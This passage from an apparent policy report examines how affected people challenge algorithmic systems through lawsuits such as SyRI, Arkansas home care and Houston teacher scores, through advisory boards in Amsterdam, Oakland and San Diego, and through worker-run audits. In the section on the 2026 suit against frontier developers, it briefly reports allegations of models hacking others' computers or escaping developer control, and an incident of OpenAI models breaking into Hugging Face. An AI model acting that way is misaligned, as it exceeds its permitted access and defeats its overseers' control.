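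The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, goes further for consumers. Each EU country designates "qualified entities", mostly consumer organisations, which can ask a court to stop a business from breaking any of a long list of EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. To get an injunction, the organisation does not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the business was careless. Such an organisation could therefore sue on behalf of people in the same position as TransUnion's 6,332.

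However, the directive protects consumers against traders. A welfare office exercising public powers is not normally a trader, and a job applicant is not a consumer. Wilk wouldn't be a consumer either if he wanted the van for his work. People in these situations have to rely on Article 80 or on national law.

Individuals can also often sue in Europe over a smaller intrusion. Ed Bridges sued South Wales Police for scanning his face while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. He was not on a watchlist, and the system deleted his data almost at once. The English Court of Appeal still ruled in his favour in 2020, partly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The police later resumed scanning under new rules.

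### The Dutch fraud detection system SyRI

SyRI, short for "system risk indication", let Dutch authorities pool their records to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. A city and other agencies proposed a neighbourhood to search, and the social affairs ministry ran the project. A government body linked as many as 17 categories of pseudonymised data, including records of work, housing, debts and benefits. A risk model then picked out people who might be worth investigating, and the labour inspectorate reviewed the results and passed on their names. The authorities did not tell these people that SyRI had flagged them.

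In March 2018 several civil society organisations, including the lawyers' group NJCM, sued the Dutch state together with two writers, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. The trade union federation FNV joined them. Dutch law lets an association or foundation sue to protect other people's interests if its statutes cover those interests, so the organisations did not have to find someone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged, which would have been hard because nobody was notified.

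The claimants did not have the risk model either. The state refused to disclose it, arguing that fraudsters would adapt. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held this secrecy against the state. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but said it could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated against people in the poor neighbourhoods where the state had used it. The court concluded that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and had no binding effect. (Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the national constitution, but they can set it aside if it conflicts with a treaty.)

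The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended, but the practice of pooling data to find suspects continued. In 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that officials had continued similar neighbourhood projects. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI", on data sharing by four partnerships of public bodies, mainly against serious and financial crime. The court had left room for a new law with better safeguards, so a fresh challenge would have to start almost from the beginning.

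### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people on low incomes to wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to set their weekly hours of care. Then the state's Department of Human Services let an algorithm decide. A nurse still interviewed each person, but the algorithm used some of the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

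Bradley Ledgerwood and several other recipients sued in a state court in January 2017, and Legal Aid of Arkansas represented them for free. Their injuries were concrete, since people were missing meals, lying in soiled clothes and falling. Within weeks, a judge blocked the department from using the algorithm to cut the claimants' hours while the case continued, and the state's supreme court upheld the order in November. At first the order protected only the claimants. Legal Aid could not easily have sued for everyone, because Congress bars legal aid organisations that take certain federal funds from bringing class actions.

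Litigation also exposed faults that recipients could not have found in their letters. Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, questioned witnesses and had the calculations checked. This revealed that the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly, affecting hundreds of people, and had left out problems linked to diabetes.

In the final ruling, in May 2018, the judge struck down the rule for everyone on procedural grounds, not because of these errors. State law required the department to properly tell the public that it planned to introduce the algorithm, and it had not done so. When the department tried to bring the method back through an emergency rule, the judge held it in contempt. In January 2019 it moved to a new system, in which an assessment determines whether people qualify and nurses work out their hours from standard times for each task, such as bathing. People who lost their eligibility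 under the new assessment soon sued over the notices they had received.

### Secret scores for Houston's teachers

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results compared with the Texas average. The district used the scores in decisions about bonuses and dismissals, and aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of teachers rated ineffective.

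The teachers' union and several of its members sued in federal court in 2014. They argued, among other things, that the district was threatening their jobs without due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Teachers could see their scores but could not check them, because SAS treated the calculations as a trade secret. The union's expert had much better access under a confidentiality order but still could not reproduce the scores. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because recalculating it could change everyone else's.

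In May 2017 the judge rejected most of the claims. He thought a rational employer could use even a blunt measure of teaching. But he let the due process claim go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were right. He wrote, in effect, that SAS could keep its methods secret, but a public employer might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people.

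The case never went to trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them, to consult a panel that included teachers, and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. It had already stopped buying EVAAS scores in 2016, when its board split evenly on renewing the contract, so the lawsuit was not the only reason the system ended. The district kept assessing teachers through classroom observation and other measures. SAS, which was not a defendant, continued to sell EVAAS elsewhere.

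| Case | Effect on the system | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI, 2018–2020 | Ended, because the court set aside the law behind it | Other data-sharing projects and a new law |
| Arkansas, 2017–2018 | Suspended for the claimants, then ended for everyone | A new assessment and standard times for care tasks |
| Houston, 2014–2017 | Already dropped; the settlement barred dismissals based on unverifiable scores | Classroom observation and other measures |

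The courts in these cases objected to secrecy, poor notice or the lack of a way to check a result. None decided that a system was too inaccurate to use. A deployer can fix the problems these courts identified and use the system again. This veto is modest, but it may be the right kind for a judge, who is better placed to decide whether the public got proper notice than how many hours of care a person with cerebral palsy needs.

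All three defendants were also public bodies. Teachers dismissed by a private school in Houston over the same scores could not have invoked the constitutional right to due process. They might have claimed discrimination, but they would normally have needed evidence about the scores, and SAS's secrecy would have hurt their case instead of the school's.

### The suit against frontier developers

Ledgerwood could point to his lost hours of care. Who has standing is less clear when the feared harm would affect everyone. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them developing more advanced models. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*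 (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity.

The California nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta want the court to forbid each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its best one on the day they sued. They also want a ban on using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

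Harms that single nobody out are a problem for the all-affected principle and also for American federal courts, which usually refuse to hear a grievance that the claimant shares with the whole public. The nonprofits therefore rely on a much smaller injury than human extinction. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models could cause (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press).

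California's highest court accepted this kind of argument in 2023. A doctors' association had sued the health insurer Aetna over its policy of discouraging doctors from sending patients outside its network. Since 2004, a private claimant under the state's unfair competition law must have lost money or property, and an association cannot rely on its members' losses. The association's lawyer estimated that staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy, including on a guide for doctors and a letter to regulators. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, Evans (2023) held for a unanimous court that staff time has economic value, so losing it can meet the requirement, even if the loss is trifling. The time must go towards countering a practice that threatens the organisation's existing mission, and time spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

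The choice of a state court therefore matters a great deal. In a 2024 case about abortion pills, the US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" in federal court by campaigning against something it opposes. California also does not require a claimant to show, as federal courts do, that the order would probably remedy the injury. A federal judge might ask how much safer anyone would be if five companies stopped and their foreign competitors carried on.

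The companies will probably reply that the nonprofits would have done this campaigning anyway. That argument is stronger against the Alliance for Secure AI, which exists to work on AI and so may struggle to name other work it gave up. Public Citizen should find this easier because it also campaigns on medicines, energy and elections. The case could continue even if only one of the four claimants had standing.

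For the plaintiffs, winning the case would be harder than establishing standing. The defendants can argue that no statute forbids them to build a more capable model, that the worst harms are speculative, and that legislators should decide. California judges sometimes decline unfair competition cases that would require them to settle complex economic policy. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had already reported lawyers' doubts about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the complaint's evidence of real safety problems persuasive, but considers the injunction much harder to justify. That evidence includes an incident in July when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The injunction would also be hard to enforce, because the judge would need a way to measure whether a new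 model was "more capable" than an old one, and someone to inspect models that the companies have not released.

On 13 November, the day after the filing, no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny.

A state government has an easier route to court. Florida's complaint against OpenAI relies on the Florida Attorney General's power to enforce state law in the public interest, so the state need not show a loss of its own. In September, the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that this request is still pending, but that OpenAI has since said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The company may have had other reasons for the pause, and it can resume training because the pause is voluntary. Florida's residents can neither make their attorney general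 sue nor stop him from settling.

### Independent, binding and slow

A deployer cannot appoint the judge, set her budget or abolish her court, so it has few ways to capture her. Unlike an advisory board, a judge can also punish a deployer that disobeys, as one did with Arkansas's department.

But bringing a case takes time and money. The claimants waited almost two years for a ruling on SyRI and three in Houston. A preliminary injunction can come much faster, as it did in Arkansas, but the recipients there who had not sued had to wait for the final ruling, more than two years after the cuts began. In all three cases an organisation supplied the lawyers. Brandt could hardly have paid them herself, and in much of Europe she might also have to pay some of the other side's costs if she lost.

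Courts also depend on what the parties disclose. American claimants can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before trial, while European procedures generally give claimants less power to obtain evidence. A judge can draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose, as the court in The Hague did, but cannot find a fault that nobody has mentioned.

Finally, a deployer can avoid a judgment by settling, as Wilk's bank could. Suppose Wexmoor's tool saves the welfare office £400,000 a year, and the office offers £10,000 to any flagged applicant who sues, on condition that she drops the case and keeps quiet. Brandt would be sensible to accept, since this is far more than she lost. The tool would keep running, and the office would still save money as long as fewer than 40 people a year sued, or 2 per cent of those it flags. Large public settlements can also leave a product in use. Claude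 stayed on the market after Anthropic settled with authors who said the company had pirated their books to train it. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a federal judge approved the $1.5 billion settlement.

An organisation that sues to change a system has less reason than Brandt to take the money. In an American class action, a judge must also approve the settlement in public, and the terms can restrict the system itself. Mary Louis, a Black tenant in Massachusetts who paid part of her rent with a housing voucher, was refused a flat because of a score from the screening company SafeRent. She and others sued, arguing that the scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic voucher holders. In 2024 SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. It also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords such scores for voucher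 holders unless independent experts had validated them for fairness.

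## Do community advisory boards change what gets deployed?

Courts act only after somebody sues, usually over a system that is already running. A community advisory board can object before a deployer buys a system or switches it on, and its members don't have to show that the system harmed them. But a board can only advise, so its influence depends on who must listen to it and what they lose by ignoring it.

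### From drug trials to police cameras

Community advisory boards spread through American HIV research. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists protested that scientists were designing drug trials without the people who would take the drugs. From about 1990, federally funded trial centres set up boards of patients and other local people, who commented on what to study, whom to recruit and whether volunteers could understand the consent forms. Researchers had a practical reason to listen, because a board that told people to stay away could ruin a trial. A board that advises on police cameras lacks this leverage, because the cameras film people whether or not they agree.

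Civilian boards that review complaints against the police are older, and opponents have sometimes got rid of them quickly. In 1966 New York's mayor, John Lindsay, added civilians to the police department's complaint board. The police union campaigned for a referendum, and voters removed the civilians within months.

Oakland, California, set up a Privacy Advisory Commission for surveillance technology in 2016, after residents had organised against a planned surveillance centre at the port. It has nine seats: one for each of the seven council districts, one for the council member elected citywide and one for the mayor. Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026) and Pandey and Saxena describe the procedure:

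1. A city department that wants a new surveillance technology drafts a policy for its use.
2. The commission reviews the proposal in public and makes a recommendation.
3. The city council must consider the recommendation. It may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights are safe.
4. Every year, the department reports on how it used the technology and with what results.

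The council can make the required finding against the commission's advice, but it has to do so openly. Few other deployers have to give affected people even this limited response.

### The warning about Smart Check

The best-documented case of a board of benefits recipients advising on an algorithm involves Amsterdam's Smart Check, the real counterpart of Wexmoor's scoring tool. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model that would eventually replace the caseworker in selecting which applications to investigate.

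Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of Amsterdam's welfare model and reconstructed its history in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to calculate a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. They chose a type of model whose workings people can follow and consulted the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, who all approved.

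The Participation Council did not change what Amsterdam deployed. Its members were up to 15 benefits recipients, other residents and advocates, who could advise the city on welfare whether or not the city had asked. Staff first presented the plan in the autumn of 2021. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, they explained the model's purpose, data, variables and bias analysis in depth. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without democratic control. It also considered the intrusion into everyone's privacy disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

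The city carried on but accepted part of the criticism. It reduced the number of variables and left out several that could introduce bias, including age. But in tests in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city's analysts then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, until it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often.

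### The pilot and the end of Smart Check

Starting in April 2023, the city tested the model for about four months on nearly 1,600 real applications, which caseworkers also reviewed. The city reported that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists reported that the model flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. They also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the earlier tests, and that it wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not checked.

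The two accounts conflict on performance, where the journalists' is more detailed, but they are easier to reconcile on bias. If a model flags only a few hundred people, a gap between men and women may be due to chance, so the city could see a gap and still be unable to say whether the model discriminated. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted about another year of testing.

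In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher who had been advising the city, urged it to end the project. He argued that the project would always risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The elected city council had learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was originally due to start. The council examined the results and endorsed the alderman's decision in April 2024.

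By then the city had discontinued the Participation Council, as of 2024. The city gives no reason in its account of the project, so there is no basis for calling this a punishment for the council's advice.

The only clear effect of the Participation Council's advice was a change to the variables. It did not stop the pilot, which began a year after the council's letter. The analysts, not the council, dealt with the bias by nationality, and the pilot's results gave the alderman his stated reason for ending the project. The journalists published in June 2025, too late to influence the decision. The Participation Council may have helped indirectly by making officials and politicians more alert to discrimination. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. But the project's staff already expected the city to cancel it if they could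 not correct the bias, so the same result was likely without the letter. The Participation Council gave the right warning 20 months early, and part of the city's estimated €535,000 spending on the project came after that warning.

Stopping Smart Check did not make the selection of applicants fair either, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered that process discriminatory too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found it hard to accept that the city rejected the biased algorithm but kept a process that was also biased. A board that reviews only new technology cannot correct bias in existing processes.

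### Oakland's commission says no, then yes

The Participation Council advised officials who could proceed without a public vote. Surveillance ordinances are meant to prevent this, and 25 American jurisdictions had passed some version of them by 2021, according to Pandey and Saxena. The ordinances often have gaps. Detroit passed one in 2021, after its police had signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the council's approval. The ordinance requires a hearing and a vote before any new surveillance technology is adopted, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

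Oakland's procedure was tested hard by a dispute over licence-plate readers, cameras that record every passing vehicle in a searchable database. The police already used nearly 300 of them, supplied by Flock Safety. In 2025 they proposed a $2.25 million contract that would also add 40 or more cameras that can turn and zoom. It would let residents and businesses connect their own cameras too. Opponents feared that immigration authorities would obtain the data.

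In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against the proposal, as Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025) reports. In November a council committee split evenly and did not send the contract to the full council. That week Brian Hofer, a former chair of the commission, sued the city, alleging that the police had broken its rules, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025). But in December the full council approved the plan 7–1. Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025) lists Rowena Brown, who had opposed it in committee, among the seven.

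The council added conditions to what the police had asked for. Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*, a news summary, mentions a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, quarterly independent audits and a requirement for two approvals before any new data-sharing. These conditions address the commission's main worry, but protesters and council members shared that worry, so the conditions can't be credited to the commission alone.

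In August 2026, eight months after the vote, the police confirmed to the Oakland Observer, a local news site, that the city still had not signed a contract. The existing cameras were still running, perhaps under an agreement with the state highway patrol, but the additions had not arrived. Nobody outside the city government seems to know why. One guess is that officials are waiting for the outcome of litigation. If so, a lawsuit has delayed the expansion more than the commission's vote did.

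Meanwhile the commission became less critical. In June 2026 it reviewed the police's annual report on the plate readers. According to the draft minutes in Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), members found by five votes to none that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safe. At the same meeting they unanimously gave favourable recommendations to five other annual reports, and the minutes record no discussion of four of them.

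When the commission certified that civil liberties were safe, it was judging a report on existing cameras, not a contract to add new ones, and the council had since attached conditions to the programme. The decision is therefore not clear evidence of capture, though it might look like it, especially as two commissioners had resigned during the dispute. The members also asked the police to report next year on whether a new data-sharing power was useful. They scheduled a discussion for July of allegations that two regional police networks had gained unauthorised access to the Flock data. It would have been more sensible to discuss these allegations before the certification a month earlier, because they could cast doubt on the commission's finding.

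The annual reports are useful even when the commission approves them with little scrutiny. The public learned from the report for 2025 that Oakland's licence plate readers had recorded plates about 638 million times and that dozens of other agencies had access to the data. Opponents could not have learned either fact by watching the cameras from the street.

### San Diego's board loses for three years

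San Diego's board also grew out of a dispute about cameras. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, which its sustainability department wanted to use to measure traffic and find free parking spaces. The police took more than a year to realise that the lights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article republished by PANA, an immigrant support group that campaigned against the cameras. In 2018 the police began using the footage to solve crimes. After protests, the city switched the cameras off in 2020, and that November the council unanimously backed a surveillance ordinance and a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board.

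The ordinance took effect slowly. Departments at first had a year to get their existing technology through the new review. In 2023, when no tool had completed it, the city extended the deadline by three years, according to Cities Today. The city also narrowed the definition of surveillance technology. The police, meanwhile, proposed 500 new streetlight cameras with Flock's plate readers, and the votes on them went as follows:

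| Date | Body | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Privacy Advisory Board | Six members against, two absent |
| August 2023 | City council | 7–2 for the cameras, 6–3 for the plate readers |
| November 2025 | Privacy Advisory Board | Unanimous for ceasing to use the plate readers until the police make changes |
| November 2025 | Council's public safety committee | Unanimous for setting this advice aside |
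| December 2025 | City council | 6–2 for the cameras, 5–3 for the plate readers |
| October 2026 | Council's budget committee | 4–0 for ending the plate readers |
| November 2026 | City council | 7–0 for ending them, two absent |

In its 2023 draft memo for rejecting the police department's plan for streetlight cameras, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board accepted that the police needed help. It objected largely because they had not provided critical information that the ordinance requires. The council approved the cameras anyway.

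The board then became unable to meet. KPBS's *San Diego council president calls for nominations to Privacy Advisory Board* (2024) reports that by July 2024 fewer than half of its nine seats were filled, which left it without a quorum. Some members had left because of ill health or frustration. Appointing members is mainly the job of the mayor, Todd Gloria, who supported the cameras, though he may have been slow rather than hostile. The extended deadline let departments keep using hundreds of older tools that nobody had reviewed, so the vacancies did not inconvenience them. They would have had good reason to want the seats filled if their permission to use those tools had lapsed without a review.

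The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, which had seven members in November 2025, identified 31 changes that the police and Flock would need to make and told the council that both were breaking the ordinance. What appears to be an earlier draft of its report recommended letting the police use the license plate readers on condition that they made the changes. The final version, *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), recommended switching the readers off until the police had made them. Switching the readers off would make the police want to finish within weeks, when they could otherwise take a year over the changes and lose nothing.

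The San Diego city council kept the license plate readers in use. According to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025), the police had agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations and were already publishing weekly audits of the system. Agreeing to consider a recommendation doesn't commit the police to adopting it. Still, the audits were a real change, and the board's chair connected them with its work.

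### What changed the council's mind

Eleven months after keeping the readers, the council voted to stop using them. Four council members had backed this in committee in October 2026. One of them, Kent Lee, had earlier supported the technology but cited residents' fears that someone could use the data against them. Another former supporter, Stephen Whitburn, said families worried the cameras were helping the federal immigration crackdown. On 12 November it emerged that the police had reportedly used the readers in an internal investigation to follow one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim. A third supporter, Raul Campillo, then withdrew his support, and the mayor promised not to veto a decision to end the programme, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a republished KPBS report.

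On 16 November the council voted 7–0. By the next day nearly all police officers had lost access, and by 20 November Flock had disconnected its services.

The council members who changed sides talked about frightened residents and police misconduct, not about the board's 31 points. The board was therefore probably not the main reason they switched, although it had put many of the objections on record and had officially told the council that the police were breaking the ordinance. The annual review the board takes part in had a more visible effect. Because the council had to vote on the technology every year, opponents did not have to persuade anyone to reopen a settled question, and the council president could move the item from December to November. The vote took place four days after the news broke.

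More than three years passed between the board's first "no" and the council's, and the cameras were recording for over two of them. Whether this was a loss depends on what the cameras achieved. The police chief said they had helped in more than 900 cases, including kidnappings and murders. That figure shows how often the police found the system useful, but not how many of those cases they could not have solved without it. The police also reported that vehicle theft fell by 20 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but they started using the readers only during 2024, and many things besides cameras affect vehicle theft.

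### Advisers chosen by the deployer

The law defined the role of the boards in Oakland and San Diego. In Allegheny County, by contrast, officials decided whom to consult about their child maltreatment tool, and Pandey and Saxena found that service providers stood in for the families. Three of the six project meetings took place early, when changes were still easy. But part of the discussion was about whether the tool would collect new data, and presenters answered that it used only data the county already had.

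Families objected, more basically, that such a tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Researchers who held workshops with affected people published this objection in 2019. Pandey and Saxena could not find it in any of the official county documents they examined, among either the suggestions the county had accepted or those it had rejected. A county could reasonably answer that poverty helps to predict which children are in danger, but it would first have to acknowledge the objection. Service providers know a great deal about families, and some surely speak up for them, but they may also depend on the county for money, and they don't risk having their own children taken away. In Dong and colleagues' survey of welfare claimants, even people who knew a claimant were not clearly better at predicting what claimants wanted.

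Companies have set up boards too. In 2018 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, appointed an ethics board of academics, police officials and civil liberties advocates. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. The concession was easy because Axon itself thought the technology was not yet reliable enough.

Three years later the board opposed a project that Axon wanted more. It voted eight to four against even a small police trial of drones that carry Tasers. Then, in May 2022, a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Within days Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon suspended the plan amid public criticism. The resignations and the publicity around them apparently swayed Axon when the vote had not. But members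 can resign only once, and their replacements may be more accommodating. Axon later set up a different advisory council. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watchlist.

### When deployers listen

Defenders of advisory boards can point to several of these cases. Amsterdam's recipients got discriminatory variables out of a model and San Diego's board got the police to publish audits, both without needing a veto. A board can also tell elected politicians what the deployer would rather omit, while the decision stays with people voters can remove. That matters when interests conflict. A victim of car theft in San Diego has as much claim to the council's attention as someone who fears the cameras, and voters didn't elect the Privacy Advisory Board to choose between them.

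This defence works best for advice on how to use a system. Deployers rejected almost every recommendation not to use one, at least at first. The main exception is Axon's 2019 decision against facial recognition, when the company had little to lose by refusing. So the cases support boards as a way to improve systems, but not as a way for affected people to stop a system the deployer is determined to have.

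| Body | Seats and resources | Information | Timing | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | Municipal body of recipients and advocates | Detailed briefings on variables and bias | A year before the pilot | Discontinued as of 2024 |
| Oakland's commission | Seats tied to council members and the mayor; volunteers without full-time staff | Draft policies and annual reports, but disputes over withheld documents | Before purchase, then yearly | Active in mid-2026, with three of nine seats apparently empty |
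| San Diego's board | Mainly appointed by the mayor; volunteers | Reports that the board called incomplete | Before purchase, then yearly; years of delay for older tools | Unable to meet in mid-2024, later revived |
| Allegheny's meetings | Participants invited by the county | Presentations by the county | Partly during design | No standing body of families |
| Axon's ethics board | Appointed by the company | Briefings by the company | Before products went on sale | Nine of 12 members resigned in 2022 |

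Five cases cannot prove what makes a board influential, especially since journalists and researchers tend to write about the ones that end in a quarrel, but access to information plausibly matters. Amsterdam's board had the most detailed information and was the only one of the five that clearly changed a model's inputs. Because its members knew which variables the model used, they could object specifically to the use of age rather than to algorithms in general. Oakland's commissioners once depended on a lawsuit that accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commissioners had requested. The nine commissioners were volunteers without full-time staff, so they could hardly have found the information themselves.

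Independence from the deployer helps a board to say no, but it doesn't ensure that the council will follow its advice. Nine elected officials share the appointments to Oakland's commission, so no mayor can empty it alone. Its commissioners voted against the police, but the council sided with the police 7–1. Public pressure wasn't enough either. San Diego's council kept its plate readers in December 2025 after hundreds of people spoke at its meeting, most of them against the readers. A board's position prevailed only when council members who had supported the technology had their own reasons to change sides.

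The timing of the next decision seems to matter more than the timing of the advice. Amsterdam's recipients gave theirs early, but the city did not have to consult them again before launching the pilot, and elected councillors had no vote on it until it was over. In San Diego, continued use of the license plate readers depended on the board's review and on votes by a committee and the full council, according to Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader*, a 2025 page on the city's website. The police lost the board's vote that year and kept their cameras, but they had to ask again the next year.

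## Can affected people audit a system themselves?

Most people affected by an AI system never get briefings as detailed as those Amsterdam gave benefits recipients about Smart Check, so some have collected evidence themselves. Drivers and delivery workers in Britain and the United States have taken part in audits of the apps that set their pay. They needed help from researchers and from a union or campaign group, and the companies did not have to act on the findings.

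### Choosing the question

Samir Haddad delivers meals for Pronto, an imaginary company that uses software to look for couriers who lend their accounts to others. In May Pronto suspended him for a week. It has also suspended two of his flatmates, who are couriers too, and he suspects the software penalises people for sharing an address.

To audit the software, he needs a question he can answer from records, such as whether Pronto suspends couriers who share an address more often than it suspends other couriers. "Is it unfair?" is too vague because it doesn't specify whom to compare or what to count.

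The choice of what to count can greatly change the result. Uber counts a British driver's working time from accepting a trip until the passenger gets out. An employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) calculated that drivers in the study earned an average of £29.46 an hour between 2020 and 2024 by Uber's definition but £15.98 by the tribunal's, before costs such as fuel. At a workshop where drivers saw both versions on a graph, they called the tribunal's "the real line".

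### How many people an audit needs

Suppose that in a year Pronto suspends 15 per cent of couriers who share an address and 10 per cent of those who don't. Haddad's suspension proves almost nothing, because Pronto also suspends many couriers who don't share an address. If 50 people from each group gave him their records, he could expect seven or eight suspensions in the first group and five in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

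Auditors usually accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a gap where none exists, and want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of people they need in each group is then roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by luck, and the last bracket is the size of the gap. With 680 couriers in each group, Haddad could expect 102 suspensions in one group and 68 in the other. To detect a gap half as large, 12.5 per cent against 10 per cent, he would need about 2,500 in each.

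Small audits can also wrongly reassure people. With 50 couriers in each group, Haddad would miss the real gap about seven times in eight. Pronto could then truthfully announce that an audit by its own couriers had found no significant difference.

### Ruling out other explanations

Even a large gap may have nothing to do with addresses. Suppose the software ignores them and suspends 18 per cent of couriers in their first year but only 6 per cent of those who have worked longer. If three quarters of the couriers who share an address are new, compared with a third of the others, the suspension rates will be exactly 15 per cent for those who share an address and 10 per cent for the rest. Haddad should therefore compare the two groups separately among new and experienced couriers. This requires more data, because each comparison needs enough people.

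Volunteers cause a harder problem. Suppose Pronto actually suspends 10 per cent of both groups, including 100 of the 1,000 couriers who share an address. Haddad's appeal for records spreads quickly through shared flats, where suspended couriers are angry, and 16 of the 100 join, along with 90 of the 900 whom Pronto never suspended. Suspended couriers make up 16 of these 106 volunteers, or 15 per cent. If a tenth of both suspended and unsuspended couriers in the other group join, the rate among its volunteers stays at 10 per cent. Haddad would find the gap he expected, even though Pronto suspends both groups at the same rate. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would only make the false result look more certain.

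How an organisation recruits people affects whose records an audit includes. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* invites drivers to join a lawsuit. Drivers whose pay had risen would be unlikely to answer, so an audit that relied on such an appeal would lack their records.

If the gap survives these checks, Haddad should send Pronto his method and results and give it a few weeks to point out mistakes. He should then publish both, along with Pronto's reply, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation. To get more than a reply, he will need somebody who can put pressure on Pronto, such as a regulator, court, union or legislature.

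### Four ways to get evidence

| Source | How it works | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the system | Auditors enter requests that differ in one respect and compare the results | How often real people meet the problem, or what a deployer does with the results |
| Donated data | People hand over screenshots, pay records or conversations | Anything the app never displayed or recorded for them, or what happened to people who didn't donate |
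| Pooled access requests | Many people use their legal right to their own data and combine the answers | Anything the company withholds, or what happened to people who didn't ask |
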